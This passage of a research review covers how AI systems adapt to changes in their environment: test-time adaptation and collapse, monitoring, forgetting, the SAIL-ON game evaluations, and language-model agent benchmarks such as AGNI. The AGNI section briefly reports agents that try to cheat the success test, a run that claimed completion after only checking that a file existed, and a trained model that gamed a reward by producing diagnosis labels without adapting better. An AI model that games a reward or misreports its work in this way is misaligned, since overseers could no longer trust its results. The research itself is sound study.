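| Test | No adaptation | New μ and σ only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% |

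On the corrupted photographs, more than 80% of the improvement came from the new means and standard deviations. Minimising entropy added less there, but more on the digits. On a corrupted version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it lowered the error from 49.9% to 44.0%. In the opposite direction, from handwritten digits to house numbers, Tent raised the unadapted model's error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Minimising entropy makes a model more confident in its own predictions, which is little help when most of them are wrong.

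These tests change how the images look but not what they show, so they are covariate shifts. Tent cannot repair a concept shift, such as a new diagnostic guideline, because minimising entropy would only make the model's outdated predictions more confident.

### How adaptation collapses

A model that labels every image "dog" with complete certainty has zero entropy. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes giving the same confident answer to every input as a trivial solution that entropy minimisation can reach. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid trivial solutions by optimising shared parameters over a whole batch, but the model can still assign every input in the batch to one class.

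*CAMA* (2026) proves this for a batch in which every image already has the same most probable class, k:

average probability of k ≥ exp(−average entropy)

Class k has at least 61% of the probability if the average entropy is 0.5, at least 90% if it is 0.1, and at least 99% if it is 0.01. A small step that adjusts a prediction's raw scores to lower its entropy also widens the top class's lead, so k stays on top. A camera that films one object for several seconds can easily produce a batch that meets this condition. The predictions may all be right at that moment, but the updates push the model towards giving the same answer later.

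Collapse can also start from errors the shift has already caused. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical imaging, found that a shift can merge the clusters of images from different classes in a model's internal representation. Entropy minimisation then reinforces the incorrect grouping. The further the predicted class frequencies were from the true ones before adaptation, the more likely the model was to collapse.

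One response is to filter the inputs the model adapts on. According to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), EATA's developers found that adapting on high-entropy inputs can hurt performance. EATA, a successor to Tent, therefore updates only on inputs whose entropy is below a threshold. It also skips redundant inputs, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). SAR, the method behind *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), combines an entropy filter with a search for flat regions of the entropy surface, where a bad update changes the result less. But an entropy filter keeps the inputs the model is confident about, so it can't remove images the model has confidently misclassified.

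Another response is to reset the model to its original weights, either at regular intervals or when something seems wrong. This limits how long errors can accumulate, but it also discards anything useful the model has learned about the new conditions. A system that resets only when necessary needs a monitor to detect when a reset is needed.

### Adaptation guarded by a monitor

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) uses a betting test, like those for monitoring over time, to decide how to adapt. The test gathers evidence that the entropies of the model's predictions have shifted from their original distribution, and this evidence guides updates that move them back towards it. Because the updates aim to restore that distribution instead of minimising entropy, they don't push the model to be certain of every prediction.

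*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) checks whether adaptation has failed by extending Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to a model that keeps changing. The extended test compares the average risk of the adapted models with the original risk. Without labels, it has to estimate the risk from a signal such as the model's uncertainty. A collapsed model is hard to detect this way because it is confidently wrong, so detection depends heavily on how well the monitor recalibrates its thresholds as the model changes.

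*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports serious problems when an adapting model and its monitor use the same errors. The study used three frozen forecasting models that predict 96 steps ahead. A small added filter corrected the forecasts as the true values arrived, so unlike Tent, it learned from labels. A conformal test martingale monitored the filter's errors, and its alarms triggered a partial reset.

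The monitor raised at least one alarm in each of 135 runs on data to which the researchers had added no faults. Some of these alarms may have been justified, because real data can change on its own. A simulation in which nothing changed provides clearer evidence. A textbook version of the monitor raised false alarms in 58 or 59 of 60 simulated runs, at a level that should have caused them in at most 3. Two consecutive 96-step forecasts share 95 of their target values, so one unusual value affects many errors in a row. The martingale's guarantee requires that the order of the errors carry no information, and this overlap violates that requirement. When the forecasts no longer shared target values, the number of runs with a false alarm fell to 2 or 3.

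Adaptation can also hide a real change. The filter adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, and its errors then looked normal, while the frozen model's errors stayed high. A team could keep a frozen copy running and monitor its errors instead. The frozen copy may also forecast better. When the true values arrived with realistic delays, the adapted forecasts were worse than the frozen ones in 29 of 30 comparisons.

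### New classes and forgetting

An update can also make a model worse at what it already does well. If a new disease appears, developers can label some images of it and add a class to the model. But the network uses the same weights for every disease, so training on the new images also changes its answers for the old diseases. If developers train it only on the new disease, nothing in the training preserves its ability to tell the old ones apart. The resulting loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting.

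*LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a stream of photographs in which the mix of 100 classes kept changing. A network that trained only on incoming images ended with 10.4% accuracy across all classes. A method that also replayed stored images ended with 60.7% when it could keep 500 images and 71.8% when it could keep 2,000.

Replay requires storing data, which a hospital may not be allowed to do. Developers can instead freeze the old weights and train a small added module, or penalise changes to the weights that matter most for the original task. EATA includes a penalty of this type.

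How much of the old model to preserve depends on the cause of the change. When flu season ends, the old rates return and the clinic will want its old model back. After a permanent change in a diagnostic guideline, the old answers are wrong, and replaying old labels would train the model to give those answers again.

### Choosing the update automatically

LargeMonitor is designed to make this choice without human help. It passes each batch of images through a frozen vision model and compares their features with those of recent images. A CUSUM procedure raises an alarm when the similarity stays low. A multimodal model (one that accepts images and text) then examines the images that differ most from the recent ones and classifies the cause as a new class, a change of domain such as a new artistic style, corrupted data, or only noise.

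The answer determines how an existing learning method, MVP-R, updates itself:

- For new classes, it temporarily trains much harder and gives less weight to images whose updates conflict with the others.
- For a new domain, it increases training by half as much and adjusts its features to the new style.
- For corrupted images, it increases training only slightly, switches off both adjustments, and skips half of the images when storing examples for replay.

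Yuan and colleagues tested this on a stream of ten tasks that mixed all three kinds of change. The system averaged 82.14% accuracy over the stream, compared with 80.51% for MVP-R with its usual fixed rules and 71.28% for simple replay. Its final accuracy was 82.24%, compared with 82.06% for MVP-R, a difference within the margin of error.

Even the accuracy gain during training may not come from diagnosing the cause of each shift. Yuan and colleagues write that their method beat responding to every detected shift in the same way, but they publish no figures for that alternative. In their other experiments, MVP-R made similar gains by changing its training intensity at every detected shift, whatever the cause. Its average accuracy rose by 1.8 points on CIFAR-100, 0.6 on Tiny-ImageNet and 3.8 on ImageNet-R.

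The LargeMonitor paper also calls the tested version an "oracle", which usually means that it was given the true cause, and doesn't report how often the multimodal model identified the cause correctly. The stream also supplied a label for every image, so the results are weak evidence about deployments where labels arrive late. LargeMonitor is a working design for matching updates to causes, but the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of that matching.

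### Learning only the missing skill

An agent whose plan fails can often correct its description of an action and plan again. Sometimes no combination of its known actions will work, and it has to learn a new action. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) limits the learning to the step that failed. In the paper's version of the pogo-stick task, a rubber tree appears, and the agent can collect rubber only by placing a tap next to the tree while standing one block away from it. The agent's planner cannot represent standing one block away.

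RAPid-Learn follows the plan until an action fails to have its expected effect. It then starts a reinforcement learner at that point, with these rewards:

- +1,000 for reaching a state that supplies what the failed step, or a later one, was meant to achieve, provided that the planner can reach the goal from there
- −350 for reaching such a state when the goal has become unreachable, for example because the agent has wasted its materials
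- −1 for every other step

The planner thus signals to the learner when the problem is solved, and the agent never has to relearn the rest of the task. The agent stores the new skill and uses it whenever the same action fails again. When exploring, a guided version of the system favours new objects, new actions and the action that failed.

The table gives the average number of steps needed to adapt, followed by the success rate after adapting. The last two columns show results for reinforcement learners that had mastered the whole original task and kept training after the change.

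| Change | RAPid-Learn, guided | RAPid-Learn, random exploration | Actor-critic transfer | Policy reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber tree needs a tap | 28,500 (95%) | 37,300 (91%) | never adapted | never adapted |
| Trees need an axe, which the agent must find | 2,350 (95%) | 1,490 (84%) | 98,000 (90%) | 557,000 (92%) |
| Crafting table on fire, water must be found | 8,610 (98%) | 5,120 (98%) | 167,000 (90%) | 790,000 (94%) |
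| Trees yield planks only by scraping | 6,820 (86%) | 1,720 (96%) | 68,600 (93%) | 193,000 (94%) |

Learning one skill was at least ten times faster than adapting a policy for the whole task. Some of that advantage comes from the planner, which started with a correct description of everything that had not changed. Guided exploration had a less clear benefit, since it was faster only for the rubber tree, the hardest of the four changes.

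A new skill can also cause another failure. After the agent learned to collect rubber, the next step in its plan was to break the tree in front of it, but that was now the unbreakable rubber tree, so it had to learn a second skill to continue. Goel and colleagues also assume that the change makes an action fail visibly, that a plan still exists and that the goal is fixed. The agent practises over many episodes, each time following its plan until it reaches the point of failure again. This takes little time in a grid world but could be slow or dangerous for a robot.

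### Helping reinforcement learners adapt

Many agents have no planner and must adapt their policy as a whole. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024), a dissertation by one of WorldCloner's developers, examines what speeds up this adaptation. One experiment compared PPO alone with PPO combined with each of ten exploration methods. The table shows how many million steps three of these methods needed to reach 95% of final performance after a change. NoisyNets adds random noise to the network's weights, RE3 rewards the agent for visiting varied states, and ICM rewards it for actions whose results it predicted poorly.

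| Change | PPO alone | NoisyNets | RE3 | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 1.50 | 0.97 | 1.21 | 1.57 |
| Lava becomes deadly | 2.56 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 7.58 |
| A walking robot's thighs double in length | 3.40 | 1.69 | 4.32 | 4.18 |

No method was best for every change. Random noise helped the walking robot, probably because the new way of walking was close to the old one. RE3 did best when lava became deadly and the agent had to find a different route. In another test, lava became safe, and NoisyNets often missed the new shortcut. Balloch suggests that ICM did poorly because it ignores changes the agent did not cause. The averages include only runs that adapted, which makes methods that often failed look better than they were.

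Balloch also tried to reduce forgetting by changing how an agent's world model stores knowledge. He added a "concept bottleneck", which passes the model's internal summary through a set of named concepts, such as whether a mug is in the microwave. This is meant to let an update change one concept without affecting the others. After training on recordings of 90 robot tasks, the model identified the concepts with an average accuracy of 91.9%.

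When the robot moved to a changed task, these concepts changed less than in versions trained without concept labels. The robot also adapted faster when it had to grasp a different object or when its path became blocked or clear, but not when only the starting position of the robot or the object changed. The concepts covered which objects were present and states such as "grasped", and Balloch suggests that location concepts may be needed to help with changes in position.

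## What the game-based evaluations showed

Most of the researchers who built the repair methods above also chose the changes used to test them. In DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), which ran from 2019 to 2023, ten teams built agents and six other teams evaluated them. A firewall kept the planned changes hidden from the agents' designers. Holder and colleagues, who include the programme's manager, argue that novelties aren't truly unanticipated if the same people design an agent and its tests.

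Each agent also had to work in several domains, so its designers couldn't tailor it to one game. The interactive domains were Angry Birds, CartPole, Minecraft, Monopoly and the shooting game ViZDoom. In other domains, agents classified images or recognised human activities. By the end, every agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in the hierarchy, in three domains and a separate military one. The programme's design teams built HYDRA, Coltrane and the later Tufts agent.

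### How a trial worked

1. Before the trial, the tested agent learns from normal instances of the task, such as ordinary games of Monopoly. So does a baseline agent, which is a strong conventional system with no mechanism for handling novelty.
2. The trial begins with more normal instances for both agents.
3. At a point that the agents don't know, the evaluators introduce a change, which lasts until the end of the trial.
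4. The evaluators record both agents' scores throughout. The tested agent reports when it thinks something has changed, and in the programme's final phase it also had to say what.
5. The evaluators repeat the trial many times, introducing the change at different points.

They then compute these measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Correctly detected trials | Share of trials in which the agent reports a change after it happens and not before |
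| Detection delay | Number of instances between the change and the report, in correctly detected trials only |
| False positives | Share of trials in which the agent reports a change before there is one |
| Novelty reaction performance (NRP) | Tested agent's score after the change ÷ baseline's score before it |
| Performance task improvement (PTI) | Tested agent's score after the change ÷ sum of both agents' scores after it |

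Suppose the baseline scores 0.8 before the change and 0.3 after it, and the tested agent scores 0.6 after it. Then

NRP = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and PTI = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 0.67

The tested agent performs at 75% of the baseline's original level. Its PTI is above 0.5, the value when two agents perform equally, so it copes with the change better than the baseline.

Neither number shows that the agent adapted. An agent that scored 0.6 before the change, noticed nothing and went on scoring 0.6 would get the same results. The evaluators therefore also calculate NRP for the first 10% of instances after the change, and PTI for the first and last 10%. If the agent scored 0.3 in the first 10% and 0.75 in the last 10%, while the baseline stayed at 0.3, its PTI would rise from 0.5 to 0.71, which would be evidence of learning.

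The delay can also mislead, because it leaves out every trial in which the agent missed the change. An agent that detects only the most obvious changes can therefore have a very short delay.

### Recovery without detection or diagnosis

Holder and colleagues report that agents' performance after a change did not depend directly on how accurately they detected it. Some agents that didn't adapt still did well because their approach didn't rely on the details that had changed. Similarly, the later Tufts agent coped better with some changes it detected unreliably than with others it nearly always detected.

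Another of the organisers' lessons was that the design teams' methods for characterising novelty did not significantly improve the agents' ability to adapt. The programme had set out to build such methods, and DARPA had asked for expertise in fault diagnosis when announcing it. The result is somewhat more credible because the organisers had no obvious reason to play down their own success. But they give no figures, and they don't describe a comparison between agents with and without characterisation. It is also unclear whether "significantly" refers to a statistical test.

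Published data from a trial of the same design may help explain both lessons. *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of OTACON, a system that uses motion, door, light and temperature sensors to recognise what somebody at home is doing, such as cooking or sleeping. Each trial covered 200 days, and the change came between days 30 and 50. OTACON's developers did not learn what the changes were until after the evaluation.

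OTACON builds a probabilistic model of normal sensor data and measures how unlikely each new reading is under that model. When these values shift, it estimates the date of the change. If its classifier's accuracy has also fallen, it discards the older training data and retrains the classifier on what has arrived since.

The table gives results for five of the eight types of change. Accuracy is relative to the baseline's accuracy before the change, so the overall OTACON column is OTACON's NRP. The values in the last column are approximate and were calculated from the published NRP and PTI.

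| Change | Correctly detected | Delay (days) | OTACON, first 20 days | OTACON, overall | Baseline after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sensors switched on | 17% | 103 | 103% | 104% | 101% |
| Sensors in one room switched off | 17% | 95 | 104% | 105% | 102% |
| Resident's routine shifts | 94% | 14 | 82% | 94% | 82% |
| Data from a different resident | 90% | 7 | 79% | 118% | 82% |
| Visitors in the home | 91% | 1 | 81% | 92% | 60% |

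OTACON missed most of the sensor changes, but its accuracy and the baseline's both stayed high, so there was nothing to recover from. OTACON's values above 100% also partly reflect better tuning, because it was usually slightly more accurate than the baseline even before the change. Pooling harmless changes with harmful ones will make the link between detection and performance look weak, even if detection is essential for the harmful ones.

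The other three changes did reduce accuracy, and OTACON detected nearly all of them and at least partly recovered. However, it received correct answers to learn from only after it reported a change, so it could not retrain without detecting one. Holder, Eaves and colleagues also tested a system with no detector that received correct answers from the start and retrained after every day. This system also recovered quickly, and its accuracy was similar to OTACON's for most changes. Detection mattered in this experiment mainly because it gave OTACON access to correct answers. In a game, an agent receives the score whether or not it reports a change, and if it keeps learning from the score, it may recover without ever detecting the change.

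### Why diagnosis may have made little difference

Holder and colleagues do not say why characterisation helped so little. The explanations below are conjectures, though some have evidence behind them.

If an agent's strategy is robust enough that it still plays well after the game changes, diagnosing exactly what changed can't improve its score much.

One repair may also work for many causes. OTACON never identifies what has changed in the home. It makes the same repair after every harmful change, and that was enough for a new resident or a new routine. It did worse with visitors, reaching only 92% of the baseline's earlier accuracy, its lowest overall result, because it has to work out who set off each sensor as well as what they were doing. The researchers suggest that a future version could add a hidden variable to its model when recovery stalls. That repair would be chosen to suit the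 problem, so characterisation may help here.

The reports that evaluators asked for may also differ from the diagnoses that agents use. In the final phase, agents had to describe each change in terms of the novelty hierarchy. Doubled gravity and reversed gravity would both count as changes to the environment, although they call for very different shots in Angry Birds. HYDRA changes the value of gravity in its planning model and can use the new value for its next shot, whether or not it reports "environment" to the evaluators. If the programme's lesson concerns these reports, it doesn't count against the internal diagnosis that HYDRA depends on.

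Finally, an agent may identify what has changed but have no suitable repair. The clearest evidence comes from a comparison of agents with people.

### People and agents on the same physical changes

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) is a set of tasks in a research version of Angry Birds. It applies eight changes, one for each type in the hierarchy, to five kinds of physical problem: hitting a target with one force, hitting it with several, and making objects roll, fall or slide onto it. In all 40 combinations, players could not avoid the change, and the solution that had worked before it no longer worked.

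The 47 human participants had little or no experience with the game. In each trial they played one to four normal tasks and then four changed ones. They correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, usually during the first changed task (the average was 1.07 tasks).

The agents played up to 40 normal tasks and then 40 changed ones. Four of them had to detect the change themselves and did so by watching for a shift in their pass rate. The best two were correct in only about 45% of trials, even though the researchers had picked the detector settings that gave each agent its highest score. An agent called Pig Shooter, which always aims straight at a pig, detected the change fastest, with an average delay of about five tasks. But it was correct in only about 15% of trials, because its results tended to be the same before and after the change.

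The researchers did not tell Datalab, which follows hand-written rules, about the change. They told the other seven agents when it occurred, so the tests measured only how well those seven adapted. The table gives the pass rate over the second half of the changed tasks, which is the last two for people and the last 20 for agents. DQN is the standard reinforcement learner that HYDRA's developers also used for comparison, and "DQN Adapt" adds a component designed for open worlds.

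| Change | People | DQN, no further learning | DQN, still learning | DQN Adapt | Datalab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs or blocks in a new colour | 95% | 65% | 66% | 79% | 37% |
| A new fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 6% | 21% | 73% | 5% |
| An updraft becomes stronger | 78% | 7% | 13% | 56% | 3% |
| Round wooden blocks become magnetic | 69% | 10% | 24% | 75% | 10% |
| The slingshot moves to the other side | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
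| Gravity is reversed | 92% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| The updraft becomes a downdraft | 78% | 7% | 9% | 45% | 8% |
| A storm starts after the first bird | 76% | 27% | 21% | 21% | 13% |

Averaged over the eight changes, people passed 84% of these tasks and DQN Adapt passed 44%. DQN Adapt and a similar agent did better than people with the magnetic blocks, but both had ten times as many tasks to practise on. After four tasks, the number people had, neither agent had reached the human level.

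The two rows of near-zero scores are the most informative. People found these changes easy. The learning agents had exact information about when each change occurred, so detection wasn't the problem. The agents chose a target and left the aiming to a trajectory planner supplied with the game. That planner assumes a slingshot on the left and normal gravity, and the agents could not alter it. Even a correct diagnosis of reversed gravity would not have helped DQN Adapt unless it could also correct its aim.

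The human results are mixed on whether noticing a change helps people adapt to it. When the updraft became stronger in the single-force problem, people who didn't notice adapted as well as those who did, probably because they only had to adjust their aim slightly. In some other combinations of change and problem, such as the downdraft in the rolling problem, people who took longer to notice the change tended to do worse. Gamage and colleagues did not ask people or agents to identify what had changed, so the study can't show whether the people who adapted best also had the best explanation.

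### Testing planners and learners on equal terms

Comparing a planner with a reinforcement learner is difficult if each runs in its own simulator. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) provides a grid-world version of the pogo-stick task that can run planners, reinforcement learners and hybrids of the two. An agent can receive the world as logical facts, as distances to nearby objects or as a small map. The software includes 12 changes that can be combined, and it supports rivals and traders that act independently.

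NovelGym measures an agent's success before the change, the immediate drop, the time taken to adapt, success after adapting, and the difference in how long the task takes. It doesn't measure whether the agent detects or characterises the change. Experimenters could still use it to test diagnosis by giving two copies of an agent the same set of repairs and letting only one copy choose among them based on the cause of the problem.

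The published experiments compared two kinds of agent. The hybrid agent is based on RAPid-Learn, which follows a plan and learns a new skill only when an action fails. The transfer agent is a reinforcement learner that mastered the original task and then continued training. The table gives the average number of steps each agent took to adapt over ten runs.

| Change | Hybrid agent | Transfer agent |
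|---|---|---|
| Trees need an axe | 68,000 | 114,000 |
| The trader will deal only from one square away | 96,000 | 351,000 |
| Fences surround the trees | 66,000 | 702,000 |
| The crafting table is on fire | 252,000 | 127,000 |

The hybrid agent adapted faster in three of four cases. The exception was the fire, which contradicts the paper's claim that hybrids adapted faster to every change. Even the quickest recovery took the equivalent of 166 full-length attempts at the task, which would rarely be practical for a physical robot.

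A fifth change was beneficial: a chest appeared containing every ingredient for the pogo stick, which could have cut a 13-step plan to about four steps. The hybrid agent never reacted, because it looked for something new only when an action failed, and none did. The transfer agent's average time to finish changed by only three or four steps, so it hardly used the chest either. Both agents kept completing the task, so an evaluation that counts only successes would not show that they had missed the shortcut.

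### What the tests leave out

All these domains are simulated. Even the smart-home trials used software that generated months of artificial sensor data from models of real homes. An agent can waste 40 levels of Angry Birds without breaking anything, so the scores do not reflect the harm that a bad repair or a dangerous experiment could do outside a simulator.

A standard trial contains one sudden, permanent change, so every instance falls clearly before or after it and the measures are easy to define. Such trials don't cover slow drift, changes that reverse, or two changes at once. Diagnosis is hardest in these cases and might also be most useful. Holder, Eaves and colleagues leave trials with several types of change to future work.

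It is also hard to tell whether an agent did well or merely faced easy changes. Holder and colleagues found no set of properties that predicts how hard a task will be, partly because difficulty depends so much on the agent. In the smart-home trials, for example, the evaluators labelled each change easy, medium or hard according to its size. One change added false signals of the resident leaving home, 6 a day at the easy level and 18 at the hard level. The hard version caused a larger initial drop in accuracy, but OTACON recovered from it in fewer days, probably because it had more examples to learn from. Larger changes also tended to be easier to detect. An average over "hard" changes therefore means little without a description of the changes.

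Secrecy makes such descriptions harder to get. Holder and colleagues consider hidden novelties essential to the programme's method, but acknowledge that they make the results hard for peer reviewers to verify. The smart-home evaluators dealt with this by keeping the changes secret during the tests, then publishing the generator and the data needed to reproduce the trials. Other researchers can now check the results, but the developers of the next agent can also study those changes in advance, so evaluators will need new ones.

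## How language-model agents respond when their environment changes

HYDRA keeps its assumptions about a cart in a list of numbers, so it can change one and test the result. A language-model agent has no such list. Its assumption that /workspace accepts new files, for example, appears only in the commands it issues. These agents also usually lack a separate monitor that compares predictions with observations, so the model that chooses the next command must also detect from the last command's output that something is wrong. Because the agent has no explicit model of the environment to repair, it adapts by choosing different commands.

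Without a fixed list of possible causes, a language-model agent can suggest causes that nobody anticipated, because the model has learned about a wide range of software faults. But nobody can look up what the agent is assuming, which makes it hard to design a change that will affect the agent.

### Building a test from a successful run

Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from successful runs. Their system, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), uses GPT-5.5 at every stage, to attempt the tasks and to design and check the changes.

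1. GPT-5.5 attempts an ordinary terminal task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them, with evidence for each and what an agent would have to notice if it were false.
3. It proposes changes that would each break one assumption, and discards duplicates and changes that look impractical or unlikely to affect the agent.
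4. It builds the changed environment and writes a new reference solution. The instructions and the test for success stay the same.
5. AGNI runs the old and new reference solutions in the changed environment. The old one must fail and the new one must pass.
6. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times and must succeed at least once. AGNI rejects the task if any successful run shows no sign of adapting, or if any run tries to cheat the test.

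In one task, the agent must count how many lines in a set of log files contain each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. Successful runs used a text search, which works only if the files store text in the usual way. AGNI stored the same logs in UTF-16, an encoding that puts an extra zero byte between the letters. The search then returns a count of zero with no error message. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini flagged the zeros as suspicious, inspected the bytes and decoded the files before counting. In a run of GPT-5.5, the model also flagged the zeros, but it repeated similar searches and concluded that the words were absent.

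Changes like this are harder to detect than a locked directory because every command appears to work. In another task, the agent had to build a login service, and a hidden setting prevented the finished program from starting. In one run, GPT-5.5 launched the program, read the error and fixed the problem. In another, it checked only that the program file existed, then stopped. An agent without a monitor may not detect such a change unless it tests its own work.

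### How far performance falls

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on pairs of original and changed tasks, with five runs per task. The table gives the success rates on their largest set, 140 pairs based on the Endless Terminals collection.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
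| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |

The average fell from 63.6% to 37.6% on one harder collection and from 56.2% to 39.8% on another. A model's performance on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well it adapted. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks, but about 12 points worse on the changed ones.

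More reasoning before each command helped some models. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and gpt-oss-120b's from 22.2% to 35.3%. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and lost about four percentage points at high effort.

The size of these falls partly reflects how AGNI selects its changes. It keeps a change only if the old reference solution fails, so the results show how agents cope with changes that break a known solution, not how often ordinary software changes would defeat them. The selection may also favour GPT-5.5, because it includes only changed tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once, which excludes any that Kimi-2.6 could solve and GPT-5.5 could not. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the changes 4 or 5 out of 5 for plausibility, but it had designed them itself.

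### Telling the agent what changed

In a further experiment, Singh and colleagues added a statement of the exact change to the task instructions, without advice on how to respond. They measured how much of the lost performance this recovered:

recovery = (success when told − success when not told) / (success on original tasks − success when not told)

If a model succeeds on 80% of the original tasks and 50% of the changed ones, but 71% of the changed ones when told what changed, it has recovered 21 of the 30 lost percentage points, or 70%. The average recovery across models was 71.7%, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%. The remaining loss shows that agents sometimes fail even when told what changed.

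This is stronger evidence that a diagnosis helps than a correlation would be, because the researchers controlled whether the agent had the information. By contrast, the organisers of DARPA's game-based programme reported that characterisation methods did not significantly improve adaptation. A diagnosis may be more useful in a terminal, where an agent that knows the cause can usually find a command to deal with it.

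However, the statement tells the agent that something has changed as well as what changed, before the agent has used any of its 32 permitted turns on a strategy that can't work. A cleaner experiment would wait until each agent ran into the change, then tell some agents only that something was different and others exactly what was different. The difference between the two groups would measure the value of diagnosis separately from detection.

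### Recognising a change without diagnosing it

To find out where agents go wrong without such help, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read each run and label the stages the agent reached. An agent recognises a change when it treats the evidence as unexpected, and it revises its strategy when a new approach gets past the obstacle. Diagnosis comes between recognition and revision. The table compares GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 on the Endless Terminals tasks.

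| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised changes about equally often, but Grok-4.20 was much less likely to go on to diagnose them. Instead, it often repeated a failed approach, doing so at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one such repeat, the next step was another repeat 45% of the time for Grok-4.20 and 9% of the time for GPT-5.5.

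Among runs that got past the obstacle, those in which the model had diagnosed the change were also more likely to succeed. GPT-5.5 completed 96% of tasks when it had diagnosed the change before revising its strategy and 68% when it had not. Grok-4.20 completed 64% and 20%, respectively, and the other five models showed the same pattern.

Diagnosis may not have caused the success, because some changes are easier both to diagnose and to fix. An error message that names a missing file, for example, helps an agent do both, so diagnosed runs may contain more of the easy changes. Comparing diagnosed and undiagnosed runs of the same model on the same task would remove much of this bias.

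GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 are hard to compare because GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 with reasoning switched off, and effort alone made a large difference to other models. The labels depend on what an agent writes and does, so a model that writes less of its reasoning may get less credit for its diagnoses. GPT-5.5 also judged its own runs, and it was given both the hidden change and whether each run had passed. It was instructed not to infer a diagnosis from a pass, but this information may still have influenced its labels.

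### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also used AGNI to produce training tasks for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each completed task. The table gives its success rates on Endless Terminals tasks not used in training.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
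| 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of the same 4,000 | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| As in the previous row, with a stated purpose for each command | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Training only on ordinary tasks mostly improved performance on those tasks, so the gap between ordinary and changed tasks grew from 29 points to 46. Replacing half of the ordinary tasks in training with changed ones more than doubled success on changed tasks, with almost no loss on ordinary ones. In the last row, the model also had to state whether each command was meant to execute a plan, inspect the environment, diagnose a problem, revise the approach or verify a result.

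The researchers then tried to reward diagnosis more directly. They gave the model extra reward for trying new fixes after a failure, provided it had first labelled a command as diagnosis or revision. The model learned to use those labels after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%. But the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. The reward depended on labels and patterns of commands, not on whether the diagnosis was correct, so a model can show more behaviour that looks like diagnosis without adapting better.

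It isn't clear how far the benefits of training extend. On TB-Lite, one of the harder collections, the success rate on changed tasks was 2.7% after ordinary training and only 5.0% after training on paired original and changed tasks. GPT-5.5 designed the changes for both training and testing, so the trained model may partly have learned the kinds of change GPT-5.5 tends to produce.

### Hidden rules that change without notice

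A terminal agent can often find out what has changed by reading an error message or inspecting a file. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have to work out a rule by experiment and then notice when it stops being true.

Each test is a series of decisions in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. For example, an agent might see eight measurements for each security alert and choose one of four responses, from mild to drastic. A hidden rule that uses only some of the measurements determines how good each response is. The rule may add up evidence, require all conditions to hold, require at least one to hold, or check the measurements in order of priority. The agent knows these four possibilities but not which one applies.

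The agent decides 96 cases in 12 batches of eight. Before each batch, it can probe the rule by inventing up to 16 cases and seeing how well every response would score. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. One measurement stops mattering, another starts to matter, and the effect of a third reverses. The agent keeps the results of its probes and sees how well its decisions score, but the cases it has already decided disappear from its record.

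The table gives each model's calibrated accuracy, on which random choices average 0% and perfect choices score 100%. Responses that are nearly best earn partial credit. To measure how well each agent recognized the change, the researchers asked it to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end. They then used an F1 score to compare the differences between the two descriptions with the actual changes to the rule.

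| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Recognition of the change | Different probes per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3% | 63.7% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 47.6% | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 44.5% | 113 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 25.9% | 42 |
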